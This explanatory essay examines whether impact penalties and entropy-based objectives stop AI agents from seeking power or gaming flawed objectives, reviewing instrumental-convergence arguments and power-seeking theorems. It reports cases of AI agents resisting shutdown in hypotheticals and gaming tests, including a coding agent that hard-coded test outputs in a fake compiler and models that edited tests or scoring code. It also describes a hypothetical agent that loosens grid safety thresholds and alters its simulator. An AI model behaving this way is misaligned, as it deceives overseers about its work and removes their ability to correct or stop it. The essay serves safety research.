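# Impact penalties and entropy-based objectives for AI: do they prevent power-seeking and specification failure?

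## Why simple objectives are thought dangerous, and what was proposed instead

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to score well on an objective written by its designers. Researchers worry that an agent that pursues a simple objective hard enough may gather resources, resist shutdown, and exploit whatever the objective leaves out. This worry led them to two families of proposals for writing objectives, impact penalties and entropy-based objectives. An impact penalty lowers the agent's score in proportion to how much it changes the world. An entropy-based objective scores the agent on how spread out some set of possibilities is, for example how disordered its surroundings are or how uncertain it is about what comes next.

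The usual illustration comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps pouring until the water overflows. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the broom as a machine running a short program. The program has a scoring function:

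$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \end{cases}$$

It searches through the available actions, estimates the expected score of each, and picks one of the highest it can find.

Even though this goal concerns only one cauldron and no amount of water earns more than 1 point, the broom has a reason to keep working. Its expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full, which can always get closer to 1. Suppose the broom estimates that probability at 99.9%. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, and another bucket guards against both. If that bucket raises the probability to 99.95%, the expected score rises by 0.0005 points, which is reason enough to carry it because nothing in the score counts against doing so. The same reasoning supports building a second broom in case the first one breaks.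 MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an earlier talk on the same example, explains the extra brooms without assuming any instinct to survive or reproduce. The program builds them only because they make a full cauldron slightly more probable.

The same calculation applies to switching the broom off. A stopped broom pours no water, so preventing the stop has a higher expected score than allowing it, and a good enough search will find a way to prevent it. The score also omits most of what Mickey cares about. The MIRI talk's mock version of his real preferences subtracts 10 points for a flooded workshop and a million if someone dies.

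The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) illustrates this in *The Superintelligent Will* with an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep using resources to check repeatedly that they meet the specification, provided that doing so sacrifices nothing it values. An impact penalty is meant to make this extra resource use lower the agent's score. In the workshop, a penalty of 0.001 points per bucket would be enough. Carrying the ten buckets needed to fill the cauldron would still be well worthwhile, but carrying an extra one to gain 0.0005 points would not.

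### Gaining control and gaming the score

The broom's resistance to shutdown depends little on its particular task of filling a cauldron. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, applies the argument to a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, so shutdown scores very badly under its objective. More space, time, matter and free energy would help it play chess, as they would help with almost any other goal.

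Bostrom gave the idea its name, instrumental convergence, and its standard statement. Some means would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five:

- self-preservation
- keeping one's final goals intact
- better reasoning
- better technology
- more resources

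Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, without having a drive to file them. Bostrom also words his claim more carefully than Omohundro. He writes about "many" agents and what is "likely", while Omohundro, in his talk, refers to almost every sufficiently powerful system. Both arguments are informal; formal results on power-seeking came later.

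Specification failure, in which an agent scores well on the objective as written while defeating what its designers wanted, already occurs in current models. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. Every model they tested did this at least some of the time in most of the eight settings, which ranged from coding to customer service.

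The clearest recent case comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of tests that the agents could run as often as they liked. A second, hidden set of tests added no new requirements but combined features that the visible tests checked one at a time. One task was to write a compiler that translates programs in the C language into machine instructions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

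An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler, 7,900 lines long, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent favoured the candidate with the best visible score, so it replaced the half-working compiler with the fake one.

Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare in *SpecBench*. More often, the agents built parts that worked separately but failed together. One database program, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. *SpecBench* also tested models from early 2026. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Cheating rates depend heavily on the set-up, though. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026)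 ran experiments with six frontier models and told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted; 33% cheated in the first round.

Apparent cheating also depends on how the instructions are worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra model had to show its "ability" at chess, and Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, engine use fell to 0 of 5 games. Five games is a small sample, but the size of the drop suggests that some of what people call cheating results from gaps in the instructions.

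Either argument can hold without the other. The fake compiler gained no power, because it used only the resources the task provided and resisted nobody. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work, describes the reverse case, a hypothetical superintelligence that really is trying to build happy, flourishing civilisations. Its goal contains no mistake, but it still benefits from staying switched on and from acquiring more matter and energy, which would let it build larger civilisations.

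The second case is a concern even though one might want an agent with the right goal to succeed, because the people at the switch cannot tell from outside that the goal is right. An agent with a reason to disable the switch removes their remedy whether its goal is right or wrong.

Power-seeking and specification failure can also occur in the same act. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. They took a small amount of control to satisfy a badly written score. But fixing one problem does not necessarily fix the other. Better tests would have caught the lookup table but would not protect an off switch. A broom that stops on command can still flood the workshop before anyone gives the command.

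Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) explain in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* why designers can't fully repair an incomplete goal by adding what it leaves out. A robot moving a box across a room may knock over a vase in its path, and the designer can subtract points for the vase. But the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption. Zhao and colleagues tried a similar repair in software by giving the agents more of the tests that combine features. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but widened by 25 percentage points on the C compiler. A general measure is appealing because it would cover things the designer did not think to list.

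### A short vocabulary

Most of the formal terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from scores. The workshop can illustrate them.

- A *state*, $s$, is the situation at one moment: the cauldron is one bucket short and the broom stands at the well.
- An *action*, $a$, is something the agent can do there: draw water, or wait.
- A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state: at the well, draw water with probability 0.9 and wait with probability 0.1.
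- A *reward*, $r$, is the score for one time step: 1 at the step when the cauldron becomes full, 0 at all others.
- *Discounting* multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that is two steps away counts as 0.81 now. The sum of all discounted rewards is the *return*.
- A *Q-value*, $Q(s,a)$, is the best expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If drawing water now fills the cauldron one step later, its Q-value is 0.9. Waiting first delays the reward by another step, so the Q-value of waiting is 0.81.

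Two more terms come from information theory. Shannon entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a probability distribution $P$ is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The broom that is 99.9% sure of a full cauldron still has about 0.011 bits of uncertainty. Thermodynamic entropy is a different quantity, a property of physical matter. For example, a puddle has more than the ice cube it came from. Some proposals switch between the two kinds of entropy.

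Relative entropy, also called KL divergence, measures how far one distribution $P$ departs from another, $Q$ (here a distribution, not a Q-value):

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If a trusted broom draws water half the time and waits half the time, and a new broom draws water 90% of the time and waits 10%, the relative entropy of the new broom's behavior with respect to the trusted broom's is 0.53 bits. The relative entropy is infinite if the new broom ever does something that the trusted one has zero probability of doing.

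Engineers already use an entropy bonus in training to reward policies for varying their choices, which makes them explore more. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of language models in small text-based worlds, this bonus did not stop agents from settling on strategies that earned high visible reward but failed a hidden safety objective. This result is not direct evidence against the entropy-based proposals, because they change what the agent is trying to achieve, not just how varied its actions are during learning.

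### What the proposals measure

The proposals differ most usefully in the quantity they put into the objective.

| Quantity | How it enters the objective | What it would track in the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Disorder of the world | Reward for lowering it | How scattered the water is |
| The agent's uncertainty | Reward for lowering it | How unsure the broom is of the water level |
| Future options | Reward for keeping them open | How many things the broom, or Mickey, could still do next |
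| Distance from a baseline world | Penalty | How the workshop differs from one in which the broom never moved |
| Distance from trusted behaviour | Penalty or upper limit | How the broom's choices differ from those of a broom Mickey trusts |

The baseline row holds the largest group of proposals. Some compare the state of the world with the baseline, some compare which states remain reachable, and some compare how well the agent could now achieve various goals. Later work on language-model agents also aims to limit side effects, but in agents that take instructions in plain English.

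Amodei and colleagues described rough versions of several of these ideas in a 2016 paper. They also considered penalising empowerment, a measure in bits of how much an agent's actions can influence its future. Other researchers reward agents for increasing empowerment, because they see an agent's options as useful rather than as a threat.

Each objective in the table can be judged by whether it still rewards gaining control and by what its definition leaves out. The crudest impact penalty that Amodei and colleagues discuss, the distance between the present state and the starting state, does badly on both. It penalizes the agent for any change to the world, whoever caused it, so a penalty meant to limit the agent's influence gives it a reason to stop other people from changing things and to hold back natural change as well. The distance also depends on how the designers describe a state. A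 spinning fan is constantly changing if the description records the position of each blade, but not if it records only that the fan is on. In the second case, the agent can do what it likes to the blades without penalty as long as the fan still counts as on.

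## What the two arguments establish and what they leave open

Bostrom's thesis combines two claims, that certain means are useful for many goals and that many agents will therefore pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates these claims because an agent can find something useful without pursuing it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe also needs the stronger claim that agents will seek so much power that their success would permanently end human control.

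Even that does not show that any real AI is dangerous. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out what else the argument requires:

- Intelligence does not bring any particular goals with it, so a very capable agent need not care about people.
- Designers cannot be confident, before they release an agent, that they have removed its default tendencies.
- A superhuman agent that values power would be catastrophic for humanity.

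Impact penalties and related methods are designed to remove the default tendency to seek power. How hard that is depends on how strong the tendency is, and several researchers have tried to prove results about it.

### Theorems about resources and power

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe made of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and the resources it commits determine which actions it can take there. Its utility is a sum of scores for the final states of the regions:

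$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ is the same for every state. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that needs some resources, without permanently using them up, and produces new resources along the way. Solar panels are the standard example because they take energy to build but later return more than that.

Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region but can extract more resources from it than it spends doing so, and can use the gain to get a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then extracts resources from that region, so the agent's indifference does not protect the people living there.

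A further theorem covers an agent whose score depends slightly on the state of the region. Say the agent can score 10 points elsewhere without the region's resources and 12 with them. If the state of the region can change its score by at most 1 point, every optimal plan still takes the resources, because 12 is more than 10 + 1. If a penalty raised that limit to 3 points, the theorem would no longer apply. This suggests that an impact penalty has to outweigh whatever the resources are worth to the task, and a more capable agent may find more valuable uses for them.

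Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world in which each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 for a unit of energy, which leaves an X, or use a unit to flip a cell. It scores points for 1s, with a different weight for each region. If a region has zero weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns all of its cells or all but one. If the region has positive weight, the agent leaves at most one 0 there and turns the rest into 1s or fuel. People who live in the region and like it as it is are worse off in both cases.

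The best-known theorems come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. To measure it in a state $s$, they draw reward functions $R$ at random, find the best return $V^*_R$ that an agent could get from $s$ under each, and take the average:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

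Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for being in the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. The fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

A choice between two doors illustrates why gaining power tends to be optimal. The left door leads only to shutdown, while the right door lets the agent go on to any of three other end states. The agent stays permanently in the end state it reaches, and only that state affects its score. If the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four are behind the right door, so going right is optimal in three quarters of draws. With a thousand end states behind the right door, going right is optimal in 99.9% of draws.

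The POWER formula also favours the right door. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the state behind the left door has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The state behind the right door has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. (That this equals the share of draws that favour going right is a quirk of the even spread.)

Turner and colleagues do not have to assume that rewards are independent, or even random. Any four rewards, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The 10 lands on shutdown in 6 of them and behind the right door in 18. When they write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean a majority of the shuffled versions of any given reward function.

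Their general results apply this counting to larger environments. If the possibilities that follow one action include a relabelled copy of all those that follow another, plus others, then under certain conditions on the environment the first action is optimal for most reward functions. Agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future therefore tend to avoid shutdown, which is a single state with no way out. In Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads only to the "game over" screen, while escaping leaves thousands of other situations reachable, so escaping is optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

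Turner and colleagues state the limits of their theorems. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully. In some environments, gaining power is a detour that is not worthwhile for most goals. The claim people worry about most, that such agents will gather resources at everyone else's expense, is a conjecture in the paper. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a dissertation that also contains Turner's own impact penalty, extends the results to many decision-makers that are not optimal, provided that changing their parameters can redirect them to different goals.

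### From most objectives to one objective

An objective that gives 1 point for shutdown and 0 for everything else sends the agent through the left door. This is consistent with the theorems, because a quarter of the shuffled objectives do the same. But it shows why a theorem about most objectives cannot settle whether a particular one leads to power-seeking. Designers of impact penalties are deliberately trying to find objectives in the minority that do not. Shuffling a penalised objective might move the penalty for a flooded workshop onto a tidy one, so most of the shuffled versions that the theorems count would no longer be impact penalties in any useful sense.

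Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that counting shuffles ignores this information. The theorems still give a reason for suspicion, because someone who writes an objective without thinking about power will probably reward gaining it. Anyone who proposes an exception should therefore be able to show where in the formula that incentive disappears, and this has to be done separately for each proposal.

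Thorstad extends the objection with an example in which someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't show that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of ways to shuffle the values so that a crime ranks highest, but it doesn't make a crime much more likely. Whether an AI is likely to seek power depends on which goals its training tends to produce, and the theorems do not model training.

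This seems right to me as far as the counting goes, but Thorstad's evidence about training is thinner.

Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent acts when it is trying to raise a score. For example, the coding agent built a fake compiler even though it could presumably have explained why a lookup table is not a compiler.

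Thorstad also criticizes how the theorems count states, by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the right door still leads to three, the agent enters Dreamland in nine of every twelve draws. Designers can therefore use this trick to make agents accept something close to shutdown, unless a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much the same and value them alike. If so, Dreamland counts as one state again, and the result depends on which differences between states the objective rewards. Impact penalties have the same weakness, as in the spinning fan example.

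### When useful power becomes pursued power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers what an ideally rational superintelligence called Sia would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow proves that in any single decision between two options, such as seizing a power station and watering a plant, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. The proof uses symmetry, since every possible outcome has the same expected value to Sia, and its value is as likely to be above that expectation as below it.

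This is consistent with the fork, where three quarters of draws favour the right door, because the agent at the fork gets to choose again. The right door is therefore worth the best of the three outcomes behind it, while the left door leads to only one. Gallow finds the same effect in sequences of decisions, where Sia leans towards choices that allow more choices later. Sia also leans towards actions with more predictable results and, in many decisions, towards keeping its present desires. Gallow finds no such general leaning towards survival, resources, technology or better reasoning.

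Keeping choices open can conflict with staying alive. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with playing than with stopping, so a Sia that commits to a plan in advance will probably play. The example works because the safe option leaves no further choices, whereas staying alive usually leaves an agent with more to do. But Gallow argues that this depends on the situation, and so does the effect of getting rid of people on Sia's choices. A world without people might offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents force decisions on it.

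A leaning can also be very small. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to pick either. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a reply to Gallow, derives an incentive against human override without assuming that goals are drawn at random, but acknowledges that an incentive of unknown size is not a prediction.

Tarsney's reply recovers more of the original claim. Tarsney treats each option as opening a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes. Option A gives more power than option B if it offers every lottery that B does and at least one more. An agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to choose A. If A extends B's set in every direction, the agent chooses A with probability 1 and will accept some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a surviving agent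 can usually produce the same outcome as a dead one by doing nothing.

Real options seldom line up so neatly, because most of them close off something. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover every pair of options and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two kinds of power on offer:

| | Rule out one outcome, the other nine equally likely | Raise one outcome to 25%, the other nine equally likely |
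|---|---|---|
| Agent that dreads one outcome (worth 0) and likes the rest (worth 1) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Agent that wants one outcome (worth 1) and dislikes the rest (worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Each number is the agent's best expected utility. Without knowing which agent is choosing, nobody can tell which option gives it "more" power.

The ambiguity shrinks as the available power gets closer to absolute, because almost any agent would value the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney therefore expects the default claim to predict most about AI systems that have a good chance of gaining such power, and much less about those that face strong rivals, large sacrifices and great risks. Even a strongly tempted agent may not seek power if it already expects a good result or would lose a lot by trying. An impact penalty is meant to impose that loss.

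Tarsney briefly considers agents with an aversion to seeking power as such. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so agents may well still tend to seek power by default. A penalty changes that reasoning because the designers add the aversion deliberately. Whether the aversion is strong enough and directed at the right thing depends on the penalty's formula.

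### How much a safe objective has to specify

The argument from specification failure now has a theorem too, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). The paper distinguishes objectives that score outcomes, which it calls consequentialist, from objectives that score actions, which it calls deontological. Rewarding the broom for a full cauldron is consequentialist, while training it to copy the way Mickey carries water is deontological. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but they leave the choice of method to the AI.

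In their model, a true reward function $r^*$ gives the designer's rating of every outcome, from −1 to 1. The designer can't write all of it down, so the agent receives a proxy, $\hat r$. The environment, $\rho^*$, determines how likely each policy is to produce each outcome. The agent learns the environment completely and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The model also requires that

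$$\hat r \perp \rho^* \mid r^*$$

which means that, once we know the designer's true preferences, the proxy carries no further information about the environment. Roughly, the designer writes it before learning how this particular world works.

Marklund and colleagues define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between two values. The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The primordial value, $\bar V$, is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward function unrelated to those preferences.

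For example, a humanoid robot whose movements are chosen by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images, however, would rearrange the world to produce the images that score highest. Extreme outcomes usually take a long series of well-chosen actions, which random behaviour almost never produces.

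Marklund and colleagues make the same point with a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single code change accepted. A highly competent agent rewarded for few outages and good results in simulated tests could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. But the argument assumes that random behaviour is safe in settings like these, and that assumption might not hold for an agent pressing random buttons in a reactor control room.

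Their main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; D\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy gives about the true reward. On the right, $\text{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the agent with the unrelated objective obtains. The relative entropy $D$ grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The attainability $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the average chance that a fully informed agent could bring about outcome $o$ if it tried. When that chance is small, the designer has to supply a long list of safe outcomes, because the agent probably can't reach any particular one.

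In a made-up example with a threshold of 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ equal to 0.001, the relative entropy is about 4 bits. If no outcome is attainable more than one time in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which would be easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues have far larger quantities in mind. For the coding agent, specifying one outcome would take perhaps terabytes, and this is multiplied by millions or billions of alternatives.

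The bound reaches that size only if safe outcomes are an extremely small share of all possible ones, because the relative entropy grows with the logarithm of their rarity. This is plausible when an outcome is a complete stream of future data, since almost every possible stream is noise. But the theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one flood is bad teaches the agent nothing about a slightly deeper flood. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. The paper leaves more realistic assumptions for future work. The theorem therefore explains how a capable agent could cause a disaster by optimising a decent proxy, but it does not determine how much information real designers would need.

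Marklund and colleagues also prove that restraint can help. If a relative-entropy penalty keeps the agent close to uninformed policies, then under a mild condition some proxy with very little information, paired with some penalty strength, does better than $V_0$. The theorem guarantees that such a pair exists but gives no method for finding it.

### Whether impact penalties escape the theorem

Marklund and colleagues do not analyse impact penalties, so what follows is an inference from their definitions. Suppose an agent's objective is a task reward minus a penalty:

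$$\hat r(o) = \text{task}(o) - \lambda\, d(o)$$

If $d$ is a fixed function of the outcome, such as the litres of water on the workshop floor or the disorder of the world, the whole formula is another outcome-based proxy, and the theorem applies to it wherever the other conditions hold. The penalty helps only as far as it carries information about what the designer wants.

The theorem does not apply as it stands to a penalty that compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. That baseline depends on the environment, so two designers with identical preferences but different workshops would end up with different proxies, which violates the independence condition. The same is true of penalties based on which states remain reachable or how well the agent could achieve other goals, because both depend on how the environment works.

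There is reason to think this escape is more than a technicality. Doing nothing requires no information about the environment or anyone's preferences, so in the settings that Marklund and colleagues consider, its result should be about as good as $V_0$, well above catastrophe. The designer can also refer to that result without describing it, just as Mickey can refer to the workshop as it already is without listing the furniture.

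An agent must depart from the baseline to fill the cauldron. If small departures are allowed, the penalty for each one depends on a deviation measure that someone had to write in advance. A capable agent can then look for outcomes that the measure rates as close to the baseline but the designer would rate as terrible. The designer therefore still has to supply information, now through the choice of measure.

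The theorem does not cover penalties on actions, such as a penalty of 0.001 points per bucket or one for departing from the choices of a trusted broom, because every reward function in the model depends only on outcomes. But if an "outcome" is a full history that records every action, a designer can rewrite a penalty on actions as a score for histories, and the theorem may then apply.

Many proposals also add the penalty to an outcome-based task reward. The agent still searches for the best outcome, and it either accepts the penalty when the reward outweighs it or finds a way to avoid it. For example, a broom penalized for each bucket has a reason to build a hose. If the designer then adds a penalty for hoses, they are back to listing things that could go wrong.

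## Minimising the entropy of the world

Reducing disorder looks like a good goal for a machine. Floods and fires leave buildings more disordered than before, while living things keep their matter in arrangements that would otherwise decay. An objective that rewards lower entropy therefore seems to favour life and penalise floods, fires and wars without anyone having to list them. Scientists can also measure entropy in a laboratory, which makes it look less open to dispute than a list of human values.

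Control engineers already think in similar terms. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, describe the usual aim of control as confining a system to a small set of states, although it might start in any of a wide range. They treat the ability to lower a system's entropy as a necessary condition for stabilising it. If $X$ is the state of the world when the agent starts and $X'$ is the state when it finishes, the simplest version of the objective is to maximise

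$$\Delta H = H(X) - H(X')$$

A broom that starts with water in unknown places and reliably ends with all of it in the cauldron scores well.

### Two quantities with one formula

For a physicist, the entropy of a body depends on how many microscopic arrangements look the same on a large scale. Boltzmann's formula is $S = k \ln W$, where $W$ measures the range of those arrangements, or microstates, and $k$ is a physical constant. Shannon's entropy, $H$, applies to any probability distribution, including one over the places a broom might be. According to *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy* (2024), Boltzmann and Gibbs both used what is now Shannon's formula, but neither called it entropy. Textbooks adopted the name after the mathematician John von Neumann promoted it.

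Thermodynamic entropy and information entropy can both be expressed in bits, and the conversion shows a problem for the proposal, which is that tidying would barely affect a thermodynamic score. Melting one gram of ice raises its thermodynamic entropy by about 1.2 joules per kelvin, or $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ bits. Hanging a workshop's thousand randomly ordered tools on their assigned hooks removes about 8,500 bits. A thermodynamic score would therefore rise as much from freezing one gram of water as from tidying 15 billion billion such workshops.

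Physicists also disagree about which thermodynamic entropy is right for a system that is still changing, such as a city. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, defends Gibbs's version, which starts from a probability distribution over the microstates of the whole system, as the one that matches experiments at equilibrium. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) argues that away from equilibrium the correct version is Boltzmann's, which applies to an individual system. The choice matters because Gibbs's entropy stays exactly constant in an isolated system, a fact Jaynes uses to prove the second law of thermodynamics. If a designer applied it to the whole world, including the agent, every action would earn the same score.

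### Where to draw the boundary

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the thermodynamic entropy of an isolated system almost never falls. Entropy can fall in one part of the system, but it has to rise elsewhere to compensate. To freeze a kilogram of water, a freezer removes 334 kilojoules of heat and lowers the water's entropy by about 1,220 joules per kelvin. It releases that heat into the kitchen, along with the energy it used, and the kitchen's entropy rises by at least as much.

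So the designer has to decide which system's entropy counts. If only the workshop's counts, the broom can lower it by pumping heat and waste into the street. The damage outside is a side effect that the objective does not measure.

If the objective instead covers the entropy of everything, no action can be relied on to lower the total. The agent can then improve its score only by slowing the rise, and living people speed it up. A resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat, which adds roughly 0.34 joules per kelvin of entropy to a room every second. Over a day, that equals the entropy that 24 kilograms of water loses when it freezes.

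### Which variables to track

Even within an agreed boundary, a system's entropy depends on which quantities are used to describe it, which is why Jaynes calls entropy "anthropomorphic". An experimenter fixes a few large-scale quantities, such as pressure and volume, and the entropy measures the range of microstates that fit them. That range reflects the experimenter's limited knowledge of the atoms and limited control over them.

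Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, points out that two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same gas without either making a mistake, even if the position and velocity of each atom are the same in both cases. He imagines two kinds of argon that are identical except that only one dissolves in Whifnium, an element nobody has discovered yet. Suppose a partition separates half a mole of one kind from half a mole of the other, and someone removes it. An experimenter who has never heard of Whifnium sees argon mixing with argon and records no change in entropy. A later experimenter who has some Whifnium can tell the two kinds apart and records a rise of 5.8 joules per kelvin.

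Jaynes warns that if somebody changes a quantity outside the chosen set, the recorded entropy can fall by itself while a fuller description shows a rise. This gives physicists a reason to track their variables carefully, but an agent scored on the recorded entropy could use it to improve its score. For example, a broom could sweep all the broken crockery into a cupboard that the description lists only as "shut".

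### Why a frozen city beats a living one

A more detailed description would account for the crockery, but it makes things worse for people. If each of a city's million inhabitants is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 places, independently of the others, their locations have an entropy of about 10 million bits. The agent can reduce this to zero by locking each person in a cell with a known address. Minimising thermodynamic entropy has a similar problem. A perfect crystal at absolute zero has the lowest entropy that matter can have, so cooling the city until nothing moves improves the score at every step, provided the heat goes somewhere that isn't counted.

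The argument from life goes wrong because an organism's entropy is far above the minimum possible. The organism takes in food and gives off heat, which keeps its entropy below the level that decay would bring, but freezing it solid would lower its entropy further.

Another gap in Shannon's formula is that it depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on what the outcomes are. The entropy is zero bits whether the broom is certain to fill the cauldron or certain to flood the workshop.

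### What a controller gains by looking

None of this yet shows that the agent would seek power. A theorem by Touchette and Lloyd, which can be explained with a single coin, helps with that step.

A coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, so it has 1 bit of entropy. A controller can turn it over or leave it alone. If the controller acts without looking, the coin still has 1 bit of entropy afterwards, whether the controller always turns it over, never does or decides at random. If the controller looks first, it gains 1 bit of information. It can then turn the coin over only when it shows tails, which removes the 1 bit of entropy because the coin always ends up heads.

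The general result is

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is the entropy reduction achieved by a controller that senses before it acts. $I(X;C)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that the controller's setting $C$ carries about the initial state $X$. $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the largest reduction that any single available action could achieve without sensing, over all starting distributions. For the coin this is zero, because flipping it only swaps the probabilities of heads and tails, and leaving it alone changes nothing.

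The proof is short. Once the controller has a reading, it faces a narrower distribution and applies one action to it, which can't lower the entropy by more than the blind maximum. Averaging over the possible readings gives

$$H(X'|C) \ge H(X|C) - \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$$

where the bar means "given the reading". Anyone who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain about the result, so $H(X')$ is at least as large as $H(X'|C)$. Subtracting from $H(X)$ gives the bound, because $H(X) - H(X|C)$ is the information gathered.

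With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the controller gathers 0.53 bits of information about a fair coin and removes 0.53 bits of entropy. The controller can't remove more entropy than the information it gathers, and it sometimes removes less. If the coin already shows heads 90% of the time, the same sensor supplies 0.21 bits, but the controller can't use them to get the chance of tails below 10%.

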